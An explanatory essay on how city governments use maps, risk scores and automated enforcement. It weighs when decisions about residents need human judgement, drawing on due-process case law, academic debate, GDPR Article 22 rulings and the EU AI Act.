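# Decision support and automated control in city government: which decisions about residents need a human judgement

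## Maps, scores and automatic action in city government

City governments decide which of their residents' buildings to inspect, who gets help with the rent, which child gets a seat in which school, and who pays a fine. Officials have used computers for this work for decades, and now use three kinds of system that do different amounts of it. A geographic information system (GIS) stores, overlays and measures location data by rules that staff set, but does not predict or decide anything. Decision support gives an official a score, ranking, forecast or recommendation, and the official decides. Automated control acts on its own output, for instance by changing a traffic signal or issuing a fine, unless someone stops it.

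The difference matters most when a resident wants to object. A landlord who receives a repair order, or a tenant whose broken boiler no one comes to inspect, needs to know whether a person made the decision and whether a person can reverse it.

### One inspection list, made three ways

Take an invented city with 1,000 rented homes and enough inspectors to visit 150 of them a year.

An analyst in the housing department uses GIS to map last year's complaints and the age of each building, then marks the blocks where old buildings and complaints coincide. A manager adds a street that an inspector is worried about and approves the list. The manager can explain the rule to a landlord in one sentence and change it in an afternoon. But complaints depend on how readily residents report problems as well as on whose heating is broken, so a map of complaints alone can lead inspectors to miss buildings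 with cold flats where few people complain. To find out where residents complain more or less readily, *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017), a study of New York's non-emergency line, first estimated each building's likelihood of a heating violation from its physical condition and management.

With decision support, a model trained on past inspections gives every home a risk score, and an inspector works down the ranking, free to skip or add addresses. San Jose has such a system. The city has more than 4,500 properties with three or more units, and its inspectors cannot see every unit every year. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), the code enforcement office worked with researchers on a model that predicts each property's risk of a serious violation. San Jose eventually inspects all of these properties, so the model mostly changes the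 order of inspections. Rankings can also leave buildings out. *Firebird* (2016) describes a fire inspection model for Atlanta that covers only 8,223 of the city's more than 20,000 commercial properties, because the records for the rest had gaps or errors. Someone still has to decide whether to treat a building without a score as safe or as unknown.

With automated control, the software acts on the scores without anyone working through the list. It compares each score with a threshold and sends the owner an order to admit an inspector, or it takes a photograph from the street as proof and sends the penalty. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives a teaching example of a traffic system in which one component detects moving vehicles, another measures their speed, and a third issues the ticket. Automated control can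 also be as simple as a fixed rule that fines every owner who misses a registration deadline.

Maps, scores and automatic action are different kinds of use, and a single product can combine them. Dallas has put cameras on its sanitation trucks, and a council briefing by the City of Dallas describes software that detects high grass, graffiti, boarded windows and collapsing structures in the images. Staff then search the results on a GIS map and work through a task list. The city therefore has a map and a model in one portal. Whether it also has automated control depends on what it allows to happen after the software flags a problem. For now, the images go to the code compliance office for independent human review, according to GovTech's *Dallas to Test AI Camera System on Sanitation Trucks*. Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025) reports that when Huntsville, Alabama,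 considered a similar system, its city administrator promised "no automatic citations or fines".

### New York City's four levels of autonomy

New York publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. For the 2025 edition, the city asked agencies to state each tool's autonomy level on a four-step scale.

| Level | What happens to the output | The city's own illustration | A tool listed for 2025 |
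|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Staff use it or ignore it at will | A case manager sees a score of a resident's need among other information | Fire Department risk scores for buildings |
| Supervised | The tool acts only with an employee's explicit permission | A manager approves an inspection route before the inspector gets it | Detection of noisy car mufflers |
| Monitored | The tool acts unless an employee overrides it | A signal pattern takes effect by itself, and staff can interrupt it | Matching of pupils to schools |
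| Fully autonomous | The tool acts without any employee intervention | A chatbot approves permit applications without staff review | Automatic captions in Zoom meetings |

The score of a resident's need for supportive services illustrates all four levels. At the informative level, the case manager may disregard the score, while at the supervised level, the case manager must confirm it or substitute another rating. At the monitored level, a manager can still reject the score but must document the reason. At the top level, the software enrols everyone above a threshold. The score could be the same at every level, but the result when staff do nothing differs. For example, if a hypothetical city's software drafts 150 inspection orders and the responsible officer has time to read only 50, the other 100 never go out under a supervised arrangement but all go out under a monitored one.

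New York took its scale from the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which adapted a typology from aviation. The OECD calls the four steps human support, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. On this scale, "human in the loop" means specifically that the system acts if the human agrees. Officials and vendors often use the phrase for any arrangement that involves a person, which covers some very different jobs.

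Three New York tools involve people in different ways. Roadside cameras record loud vehicles, software classifies the noise and tries to read the number plate, and staff check the recordings before anyone issues a summons. At Homebase, a programme that helps households stay out of homeless shelters, applicants earn points for their answers to a questionnaire, and those above a threshold qualify for fuller help such as money and case management. Workers can override a limited number of these results, and only with a supervisor's permission. The Fire Department uses scores from one to nine to schedule inspections among roughly 330,000 buildings. People would commonly say that all three have a human in the loop. But the noise reviewer has the evidence on screen and can reject a case, while a Homebase worker who thinks a score is wrong has to persuade a supervisor. The same ambiguity arises in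 lending. The OECD's (2022) slides on the framework place an example credit-scoring system "on the loop", with a bank employee as its user and a customer who cannot opt out.

The scale also leaves out a lot of software. To appear on New York's list, a tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or similar methods, must make or help make decisions, and must materially affect the public. Guidance from the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation excludes an online form that applies eligibility criteria from state law, although the form helps determine who gets a benefit. It also excludes a dashboard of performance figures, even if managers use it to decide where to move staff between neighbourhoods. Much conventional GIS and a good deal of automated control by fixed rules would be excluded for the same reason. City & State (2026) reports that critics call the list imperfect.

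### Legal effect, and the ranking that comes before it

A decision has a legal effect when it changes a person's rights, duties, benefits or liabilities. A fine does this, as does a refusal of aid or a school placement. Signal timing generally doesn't. In midtown Manhattan, the city measures travel times with sensors, and software picks the signal plan that should keep traffic moving. A driver who waits an extra twenty seconds has lost no entitlement and has nothing to appeal. Signal timing is an operational choice that the city can judge by how well traffic flows.

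New York's agencies gave the midtown signals, the school match and the Homebase questionnaire the same autonomy level, "monitored". One of these tools times traffic lights, another allocates school seats, and the third governs access to help for families close to losing their homes. An autonomy level therefore cannot tell a city by itself where it needs a person. The stakes have to come from somewhere else. (Data protection law adds a further test, whether a decision is "solely automated", which has a technical meaning of its own.)

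Many decisions fall between fines and traffic lights, and in these the city uses a ranking to choose who gets attention. New York's Tenant Harassment Risk Model scores residential buildings from 0 to 100, and city staff use the scores to choose where to knock on doors and offer tenants help. Tenants in a low-scoring building may never get that visit, and because nobody has refused them anything, they get no letter and have nothing to appeal. The housing inspection list works the same way. Being on the list changes no one's rights, but an inspection may lead to a repair order for the owner, and a tenant whose building isn't inspected may be left with dangerous wiring.

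Dallas already shows how an automated score can lead to a fine. The city's software gives homes a "blight score" from 1 to 4. By early September 2026 it had flagged more than 21,000 properties and the city had sent about 1,800 courtesy notices, which can later become fines, according to Carter (2026), in *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House*. By 18 September the city had issued almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations, according to Brown (2026), in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*. Residents have begun to dispute the scores. TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026) describes one who challenged a score over the paint on a chimney.

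This middle ground also complicates general claims about what cities do with AI. In *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, Dedyaev (2026) compared thirty American cases and concluded that federal agencies lean towards control, meaning surveillance and enforcement, while cities lean towards support for services and everyday operations. The study counts detecting violations as control and preventing social risks as support, but an inspection ranking does both. Dedyaev classified mixed cases by whichever function had the most direct consequences for the people concerned, which is sensible but leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. The thirty cases were also used to identify patterns and are not a representative sample. The conclusion about cities is plausible for chatbots and captions, but it fits the Dallas trucks badly.

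### Four things to measure

Any comparison of maps, scores and automatic action needs criteria that someone could check. This one uses transparency, accountability, equity and speed.

Transparency requires that residents can learn both that the city used a system and why the system gave a particular result. A city could measure the first by the share of decision letters that mention the system, and the second by the share of people asking for reasons who receive ones specific to their case. Cities often provide one without the other. New York tells the public that software classifies vehicle noise, but the training data belong to the vendor, so an outsider cannot examine why the software classified one sound as a muffler and another as a horn. For a driver facing a summons, the recording is more useful than the training data because anyone can listen to it.

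Accountability means that an identifiable person or office answers for the decision and can correct it. This can be checked by asking for the name of that person or office and counting how often they change a result. At Homebase, the worker who meets the applicant does not provide this accountability alone.

Contestability is a resident's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute them and have the decision changed. The definition refers to residents because a system's user may be someone else. In its summary of the framework, the OECD (2022) asks whether users can challenge or correct a system's output, but in the credit-scoring example the user is the bank employee. Read literally, that criterion could be met even if the customer had no way to object.

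Equity concerns how errors and benefits are distributed across groups. In the housing example, a needless inspection takes up an owner's morning, while a missed one leaves a tenant in danger, so an average over all homes doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. Unfairness can also come from an odd choice of data. Chicago ranks restaurants and other food businesses for inspection, and one of its model's predictors was the group an establishment's inspector belonged to. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) found that this unfairly raised the risk scores of some establishments, even ones that had passed their last inspection, and recommended that the city remove the predictor.

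Speed can mean the time taken to reach a decision or the time taken to correct a wrong one. Automated control is almost by definition faster at reaching decisions, but its mistakes may take longer to correct than those made with a paper map. A manager who drew up an inspection list by hand can remove a wrong address in a minute, while a property owner who gets an automatic penalty has to wait for whoever handles appeals.

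### Two ways to count false alarms

Disputes about these systems often turn on error rates, and two of them are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that it should not have flagged. Suppose that 100 of the invented city's 1,000 homes have a serious violation and that the model flags 150:

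- All rented homes: 1,000
- Homes with a serious violation: 100
- Sound homes: 900
- Homes the model flags: 150
- Flagged homes with a violation: 60
- Flagged homes that are sound: 90
- Homes with a violation that the model misses: 40
- Sound homes that the model leaves alone: 810
- False positive rate: 90 ÷ 900 = 10%
- False discovery rate: 90 ÷ 150 = 60%

A vendor can advertise that the model wrongly flags only one sound home in ten, while a landlords' association can reply that six flags in ten are wrong. Both figures are correct, but the second is the relevant one for an owner who has just received an automatic penalty. The gap between the two figures widens as violations become rarer. If only 20 homes had a serious violation and the model had the same error rates, it would catch 12 of them and wrongly flag 98 sound homes, raising the false discovery rate to 89%.

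Overall accuracy shows none of this. The model above classifies 870 of 1,000 homes correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly. Violations were also rare in the New York heating data in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, where only 5.14% of the buildings drew one between 2013 and 2016. The hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation, is also an imperfect measure. Chicago's inspectors found more violations after the city introduced its model, but *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* concluded that the model might not be the cause and advised the city to find other measures of success.

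An outsider also can't calculate either rate from the published Dallas figures. About 1,800 of the more than 21,000 flagged properties received notices. Staff may have rejected the other 19,000 or so flags, or may not have reached them yet. Even perfect review records would cover only the homes a city flagged. To find the 40 bad homes that the model missed, and to calculate a false positive rate, a city has to inspect homes that the model didn't flag. San Jose can do that more easily than most cities because it eventually inspects all its apartment buildings.

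## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision

People who say that a human should make a decision may want fewer mistakes, room for exceptions, or someone who answers for the result. A city can provide one of these without the others. For example, a parking officer may misread more number plates than a camera does but be the only one who can excuse a driver who stopped to help an injured cyclist. The argument for each therefore depends on different facts. Much of the theory starts from how officials used their discretion before software took over part of their work.

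### From the counter to the code

The classic account of that freedom is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. The book covers public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. The rules they apply are often vague or contradictory, and they have too many cases and too little time, so their daily choices determine much of what residents get from government. Lipsky found it paradoxical that these jobs are scripted but also require improvisation. A parking officer who finds a van outside a nursing home with its hazard lights on can write a ticket or wait five minutes. Waiting may be kind, but nobody records it, and the officer could wait only for drivers who look respectable.

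Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that information technology moves this discretion from officials to analysts and software designers. At first officials still handle individual cases, but on a screen and within a program's forms and menus. Later they no longer handle routine cases. In the parking example, a designer sets the grace period once for every driver in the city, at two minutes or ten, without ever seeing the van outside the nursing home. Bovens and Zouridis thought that technology had almost perfected the application of the law, but they asked how such agencies could guarantee fairness in difficult cases. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied the idea to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions, which would include a city that ranks buildings for inspection.

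Designers can also change the law by accident. The law professor Danielle Citron gave examples from Colorado's public benefits software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). The system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, although federal and state law forbade those limits. It also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Programmers had in effect written new rules without the public notice and comment that rulemaking normally requires. Citron also reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would be hard to automate.

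These cases show designers gaining discretion, but front-line staff do not always lose theirs. Goldsmith and Yang's *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) reviewed studies on both sides and concluded that the effect depends on the task. In two Swedish municipalities, for instance, software suggested decisions on routine applications for social assistance, but caseworkers kept the final say when the data were inconsistent or a client's circumstances were unusual.

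### Rules, standards and the right to a hearing

Citron used the difference between rules and standards to identify which decisions a city should leave to staff. A rule settles the outcome once someone knows the facts, as in "owners must register by 1 March". A standard requires someone to weigh circumstances, as in "the department may extend the deadline for good reason". Citron would automate rules where consistency matters more than flexibility. She would leave decisions to staff where the law says that an official "may" act, where people can plead extenuating circumstances, or where a term in the law requires the official to weigh conflicting values.

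When Citron wrote, decision software worked from outcomes that programmers had fixed in advance. Generative AI can now also draft decisions that apply a standard. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a planned Nevada tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence in contested unemployment claims, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. Citron's distinction still identifies where a legislature gave an official a choice, but it is no longer a reliable guide to what software can do.

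American constitutional law approaches the question through residents' right to "due process" before government takes away their liberty or property. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver owed a hearing to people whose special tax depended on facts about each of them. In 1915 it held that Colorado did not owe one to everyone affected by an across-the-board tax. Decision software resembles both situations, because the same code sets policy for thousands of people and decides each person's case. Citron argues that residents can end up with neither a say in the rule nor a useful explanation of the result.

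*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) began with New York City residents who had lost welfare payments. The Supreme Court held that before stopping payments, officials had to offer a hearing where recipients could present evidence and question adverse witnesses before an impartial decision maker. The Court reasoned that a family whose welfare was stopped by mistake might have nothing to live on while it waited for a later hearing.

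Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to require the same hearing before the government stopped a man's disability benefits. Those payments did not depend on financial need, and officials could decide most cases from medical records. He could have a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. The case left a test with three factors:

1. The private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose.
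2. The risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

Neither case was about whether a computer may decide, and the test sets only how much procedure is required, not who or what carries it out. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that due process generally requires a person to check a machine's decision. The three factors are still useful for working out where a person's time would do the most good.

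### A parking charge and a benefit cut-off

Suppose a city uses software to send a $60 charge when a camera records a car overstaying in a loading bay, and to stop $800 a month in rent aid when records suggest that a household earns too much. The city is considering offering everyone a hearing before either decision takes effect. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, read the *Mathews* test as an instruction to minimise the combined cost of errors and procedure. On that reading, a hearing is worthwhile if the harm it prevents per case exceeds its cost. All the figures below are invented.

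| | Parking charge | Benefit cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one wrongful decision | $100 | $8,000 |
| Share of decisions that are wrongful, without a hearing | 5% | 10% |
| Share that are wrongful, with a hearing first | 2% | 4% |
| Harm prevented per case | $3 | $480 |
| Cost of the hearing | $150 | $150 |
| Aid paid to ineligible households during a one-week wait, averaged over all cases | none | $180 |
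| Total cost per case | $150 | $330 |

A hearing is justified for the benefit but not, by a wide margin, for the parking charge. A cheaper safeguard may still suit parking. If having a clerk check the photograph costs $1 and cuts wrongful charges from 5% to 3%, the check prevents $2 of harm per case. The city could then hold hearings afterwards, only for drivers who dispute the charge. The private interest grows if an unpaid charge doubles and the city eventually tows a car the driver needs for work, so the towing decision may deserve more procedure than the original $60 charge.

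The result for the benefit depends on how quickly the city holds hearings and on the estimated harm of an eviction. If the city takes a month to arrange a hearing, it pays an average of $720 to ineligible households in the meantime, and the total cost of $870 exceeds the harm prevented. Halving the $8,000 estimate of what an eviction costs a family also reverses the result, and no one can calculate that figure exactly. In *Goldberg*, the Court considered the expense of continued payments but still required hearings, adding that officials could reduce the expense by holding them promptly.

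Citron points out a flaw in applying the test one case at a time. Say an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the benefit software. No court would order that to protect one household from an $8,000 loss. But suppose the software stops aid for 1,000 households a year, 100 of them wrongly, and one coding mistake causes 30 of those errors. Correcting it prevents $240,000 of harm in the first year. The city has to pay for a hearing in every new case, but applying the corrected code to later cases costs almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to a parking camera whose clock runs ten minutes fast. It could produce thousands of wrongful charges, none of them large enough for a driver to hire an expert.

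### Whether people make fewer mistakes

In the invented figures, a hearing reduces error. Huq's main objection to a right to a human decision is that a hearing often won't. Huq accepts that machine learning is not suited to questions of cause or to ethical judgements, and limits the claim to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and for which they have good historical data, such as welfare eligibility and bail. For these decisions, Huq argues that machines will often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than people do, and that a person who reviews the machine's output may add more errors than they remove.

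Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, officials went back to choosing where to dig themselves, and found defective pipes far less often. This is about as favourable a case for software as a city will have, because digging reveals whether the prediction was right and nothing a household could tell officials would change what the pipe is made of.

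Huq's other evidence comes from the criminal courts. Federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, a kind of paper algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew, and one study found that they had doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could serve six months longer. This is good evidence that officials with more discretion treat like cases differently, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody knows the correct sentence. Huq concedes that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed. Studies of probation officers provide more direct evidence about error. They found that officers' predictions of who would reoffend became less accurate when they overrode risk scores. But a caseworker with a tenant's payslips may have information that the software lacks, and those studies don't show how much that helps.

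Bringing in a person only when someone appeals the software's decision may not avoid the problem. Huq argues that people with weak cases appeal too, and that reviewers cannot always tell those cases from strong ones. Of the 1,000 households that lose rent aid, 100 lose it wrongly. If half of those 100 and a fifth of the other 900 appeal, and the reviewer decides 80% of appeals correctly, 40 households that deserve aid will get it back, but so will 36 that don't. The number of errors falls only from 100 to 96.

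But a count of errors treats those two groups as equal. The 40 households may have kept their homes, while the 36 cost the city some money. Huq answers that this money could have gone to other people in need, which is true if the programme has a fixed budget and a waiting list. A different reply is that rights should not depend on totals. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights based on a projection that they would be better off. By this argument, which is about answerability, a household has a claim to be heard even if hearings leave the overall error rate unchanged.

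Human review causes delays, which mostly harm residents. In 1976 a federal court in Connecticut found that the delay in disability appeals had itself denied applicants due process. Nevada's officials hoped their tool would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee working forty hours a week would then decide 480 cases instead of 13, and hundreds of people would learn sooner whether they would receive any money. But a referee with only five minutes cannot reread a long transcript. According to AUSPUBLAW, a referee who agrees with the recommendation signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise the document and the department investigates the discrepancy. Agreeing is therefore easier, especially when time is short. A city could save more time at less risk by letting software approve clear cases immediately and giving staff three hours for each proposed refusal.

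In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it odd that lawmakers insist more firmly on a human as the stakes rise, given how well automation performs in some high-stakes fields. If the only aim is fewer mistakes, Lobel has a point, because high stakes make errors worse whether a person or software makes them. A city that wants a human decision in order to reduce mistakes needs to compare the error rates of the software alone and the software with a reviewer on the same cases. It also needs to know whether the reviewer will have information that the software lacks, and enough time to use it.

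### Room for exceptions

Some people want officials to be able to depart from the usual result even when the software has applied the rule correctly. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) accept that people decide badly in many ways, but argue that this does not settle whether software should replace them, because decisions about humans involve special emotional and moral considerations.

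Huq answers that mercy is by definition something to which nobody has a right, so the hope for it cannot support a right to a human decision. Huq also argues that many laws list the relevant facts in advance. If the speed limit is fifty miles an hour, a driver's good reasons for doing sixty don't matter, and a human reviewer has nothing to add. Where the software keeps missing a fact that does matter, Huq would rather improve the data than correct cases one at a time.

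The second answer works for a closed rule with correct data, such as a fixed time limit in a loading bay. Benefit rules are often less clear-cut. Suppose the law limits rent aid to households whose "regular income" is below $2,000 a month, and the software treats a tenant's one-off back payment as a monthly wage. Someone has to decide what counts as regular before the limit can be applied. Better data would help later tenants, but it would not give this one a decision before the rent is due.

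*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in a recommendation that followed a workshop of officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. It says that automated features should never displace the criteria in the law. If the legal standard is "medical necessity", the factors in the software cannot be the only way to prove it, and a person with a right to contest the decision must be able to present others. On this approach, an exception is often the correct application of the law to facts that the software's designers didn't anticipate.

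Whether a human provides this flexibility depends on how the law is worded, whether important circumstances are missing from the data, and whether the official may act on them. New York's Homebase workers can override only a limited number of results, so a family's chance of an exception may depend on how many others a worker has already requested. Exceptions also depend on who asks for them. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who appeals, and Landau and colleagues warn that low-income people find it especially hard to contest decisions. A city that offers exceptions only on request may therefore give most of them to residents who have the confidence and time to ask.

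### Someone who answers for the decision

A resident may also want to face a person who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Huq is sceptical of this argument too, because many official decisions come without reasons and a hurried hearing before a powerful stranger can be humiliating. Some welfare recipients might prefer an impersonal form to an official who makes them feel judged. That is plausible when an application goes well, but after a refusal the applicant needs somebody with the power to change the result.

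Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't perform the checks these policies expect of them, a claim that rests largely on experiments with algorithmic advice, and that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. If a city buys software to manage rent aid and has a clerk sign each decision to end aid, it can assure the council that a human makes every decision. If a family then loses its home by mistake, the clerk takes the blame instead of the vendor or the managers who chose the software.

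Green proposes that institutions take on the job that these policies give to individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Huq also prefers scrutinizing whole systems to reviewing single cases, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one from a tool that has sound training data and meets the industry's usual standards. Huq's right would be enforceable in court, whereas Green's proposal relies on democratic approval.

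Neither proposal does much to help the tenant with the back payment, because a system can pass every test and still be wrong about one household. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to build in ways to contest decisions from the start. Agencies should tell people that software contributed to a decision, in enough detail for them to know what they must show to contest it. The agency should keep records that let it reproduce the decision, and vendors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. The agency should also be able to stop using a system if its decisions prove too hard to contest.

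They apply these recommendations to decision support as well as to automated decisions, and give the example of a loan officer who is allowed to approve only applicants with credit scores above 580. An officer who turns down someone with a score of 580 has technically made the decision, but had no other choice. The recommendations answer part of Green's objection, since a resident with good evidence can catch a mistake that a tired reviewer missed. Someone at the agency must still have the authority and time to respond.

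Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful about what AI can do for such officials. Discretion and accountability usually trade off, because supervisors find it harder to audit decisions that staff have tailored to individual cases. Under what they call "accountable discretion", AI would increase both. Software would take over routine work and record decisions, so caseworkers would have more freedom to use their judgement and managers could check it more easily. In the Swedish town of Mölndal, automating routine eligibility checks gave caseworkers more time for clients, and in Malmö it allowed more follow-up meetings.

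The argument is conceptual, and the paper also reports counterexamples. Employability scores in Swiss job centres nudged caseworkers towards clients who were easier to place, and judges in Pennsylvania often ignored risk scores that they didn't understand. The record of decisions also serves managers first, and if only they can read it, it makes the caseworker answerable to the department. To make the department answerable to the tenant as well, the city has to send the relevant part of the record with the cut-off letter and name an official who can reverse the decision, and it has to do both before it stops paying the rent.

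## Laws on when a person must decide

Legislatures rarely require a person to make every official decision. Some ban automated decisions and then list exceptions, while others allow them and give residents a right to challenge the result. An automated decision to stop a family's rent aid could therefore be lawful in Manchester and unlawful in Vienna, even if both cities used the same software. Germany's general rule allows full automation only where the law leaves officials no choice, and China requires agencies to check camera recordings before they fine anyone.

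### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also describes it as a general ban with exceptions listed in law.

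The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises while protecting the person's rights. The first two seldom help a city. A family has no contract for its rent aid, and its consent means little if it could lose the money by refusing. In practice, a city that wants to stop aid automatically needs a statute that allows it. The family can then demand that a person look at the case, listen to its side and consider its objection. The conditions are stricter if the software uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

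The ban has limits that matter to cities. It protects people but not companies, so a property firm that receives an automatic fine cannot rely on it. It covers only decisions with a significant effect, which rules out traffic signals and probably most inspection lists. It also applies only if the decision is "solely" automated, so a city can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision. Courts have had to work out how large that part must be.

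### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. The company explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

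If only the bank counted as making the decision, it could not explain the score, because SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not count as having decided anything. Blasek (2025), in a presentation on the case, calls this a gap in legal protection where three parties are involved.

A city can create the same gap when it buys scores from a vendor. Suppose a vendor scores households for suspected overpayment of rent aid, and a caseworker stops the aid of nearly everyone above a threshold. Under SCHUFA, the vendor's scoring may be the automated decision even though a caseworker signs every letter. The argument for treating the scoring as the decision is much weaker if the caseworker uses the scores only to choose which files to read first and then decides from the documents.

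The Court did not set a threshold for relying "strongly" on a score, and a city cannot derive one from how often caseworkers agree with the software. If caseworkers follow the software in 990 of 1,000 cases, they have caught every mistake if it is right in exactly those 990, but have let at least 90 mistakes through if it is right in only 900. To find out which is true, the city has to examine a sample of cases independently of the score.

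### What a resident can learn about the result

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. As Blasek notes, the firm did not have to disclose the algorithm. Most people would have learned little from a complex formula, and the Court suggested that the firm could instead explain how different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

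The software wrongly counted the tenant's one-off back payment as a monthly wage. Telling the tenant that the aid would have continued without that payment would be far more useful than providing a copy of the source code, because the tenant would then know which document to bring.

But this right may not apply if a caseworker takes part in the decision. A June 2026 ruling of Austria's high administrative court records a lower court's view that the duty to explain applies only if Article 22 does (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). On that view, a city that adds meaningful human review is subject to neither the ban nor this duty. The tenant would have to rely on other law, such as the ordinary duty of public authorities to give reasons.

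### How much human involvement is enough

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, quotes the usual test from guidelines by European data protection authorities. Human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk's review fails this test if the clerk may not depart from the system's score or cannot understand the case.

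In September 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the test to a public service. The country's Public Employment Service had developed AMAS, a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, before its planned national launch. The employment service won its first appeal, but according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), a higher court overturned that judgment and called for a new legal review. The Federal Administrative Court again sided with the employment service in the 2025 ruling. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court found advisers kept meaningful authority to decide and could override the system.

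Shoosmiths lists the controls that counted against a finding of "solely" automated processing:

- Advisers had training in making their own assessments.
- Staff routinely scrutinised the results.
- The service kept records.
- Advisers discussed the result with the jobseeker.
- Jobseekers had a right to an independent review.
- The service moderated the decisions that advisers took.

According to NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, advisers were instructed to treat the score as a second opinion, talk with every client, take clients' worries seriously and record any disagreement with the score. The service also planned to monitor whether advisers were routinely adopting the scores. New York's Homebase programme, which tightly limits overrides, would have more trouble passing this test.

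The court had to judge AMAS mostly by its design, because the employment service never ran it nationally and had no long-term records of how often busy advisers disagreed with it. Those records will never exist, since the service had to delete all the data after the ban and the project is over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. A city could copy all of these controls and still have caseworkers who accept every score because they have many more files to read. The monitoring would be the most useful control to copy, because it is the only one that could reveal that caseworkers were doing this.

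The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 by moving away from a general ban. In early 2026, a draft compromise among EU governments appeared to drop this change, and EDRi welcomed its removal on behalf of digital rights groups in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposal was one half of a larger package. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the two halves had "diverged sharply". The half on AI had reached provisional agreement in May and has since become law.

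### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both decision support and automated control, but only when they use AI, and mainly for a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits or assign people to schools. Ranking buildings for inspection is not on the list. A fixed rule that fines every owner who registers late is not AI under the Act, whatever the size of the fine.

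For a listed use, the developer must build the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The developer must also help that person stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. The city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell residents when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

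A city must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The 2026 amendment lets a city refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, though that assessment may not cover a tenant's risk of eviction in much detail. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office will also provide a questionnaire template.

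Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Duty for the listed public uses | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Explain an individual decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026; the amendment did not postpone it |
| Human oversight and rights assessment, for systems introduced from December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
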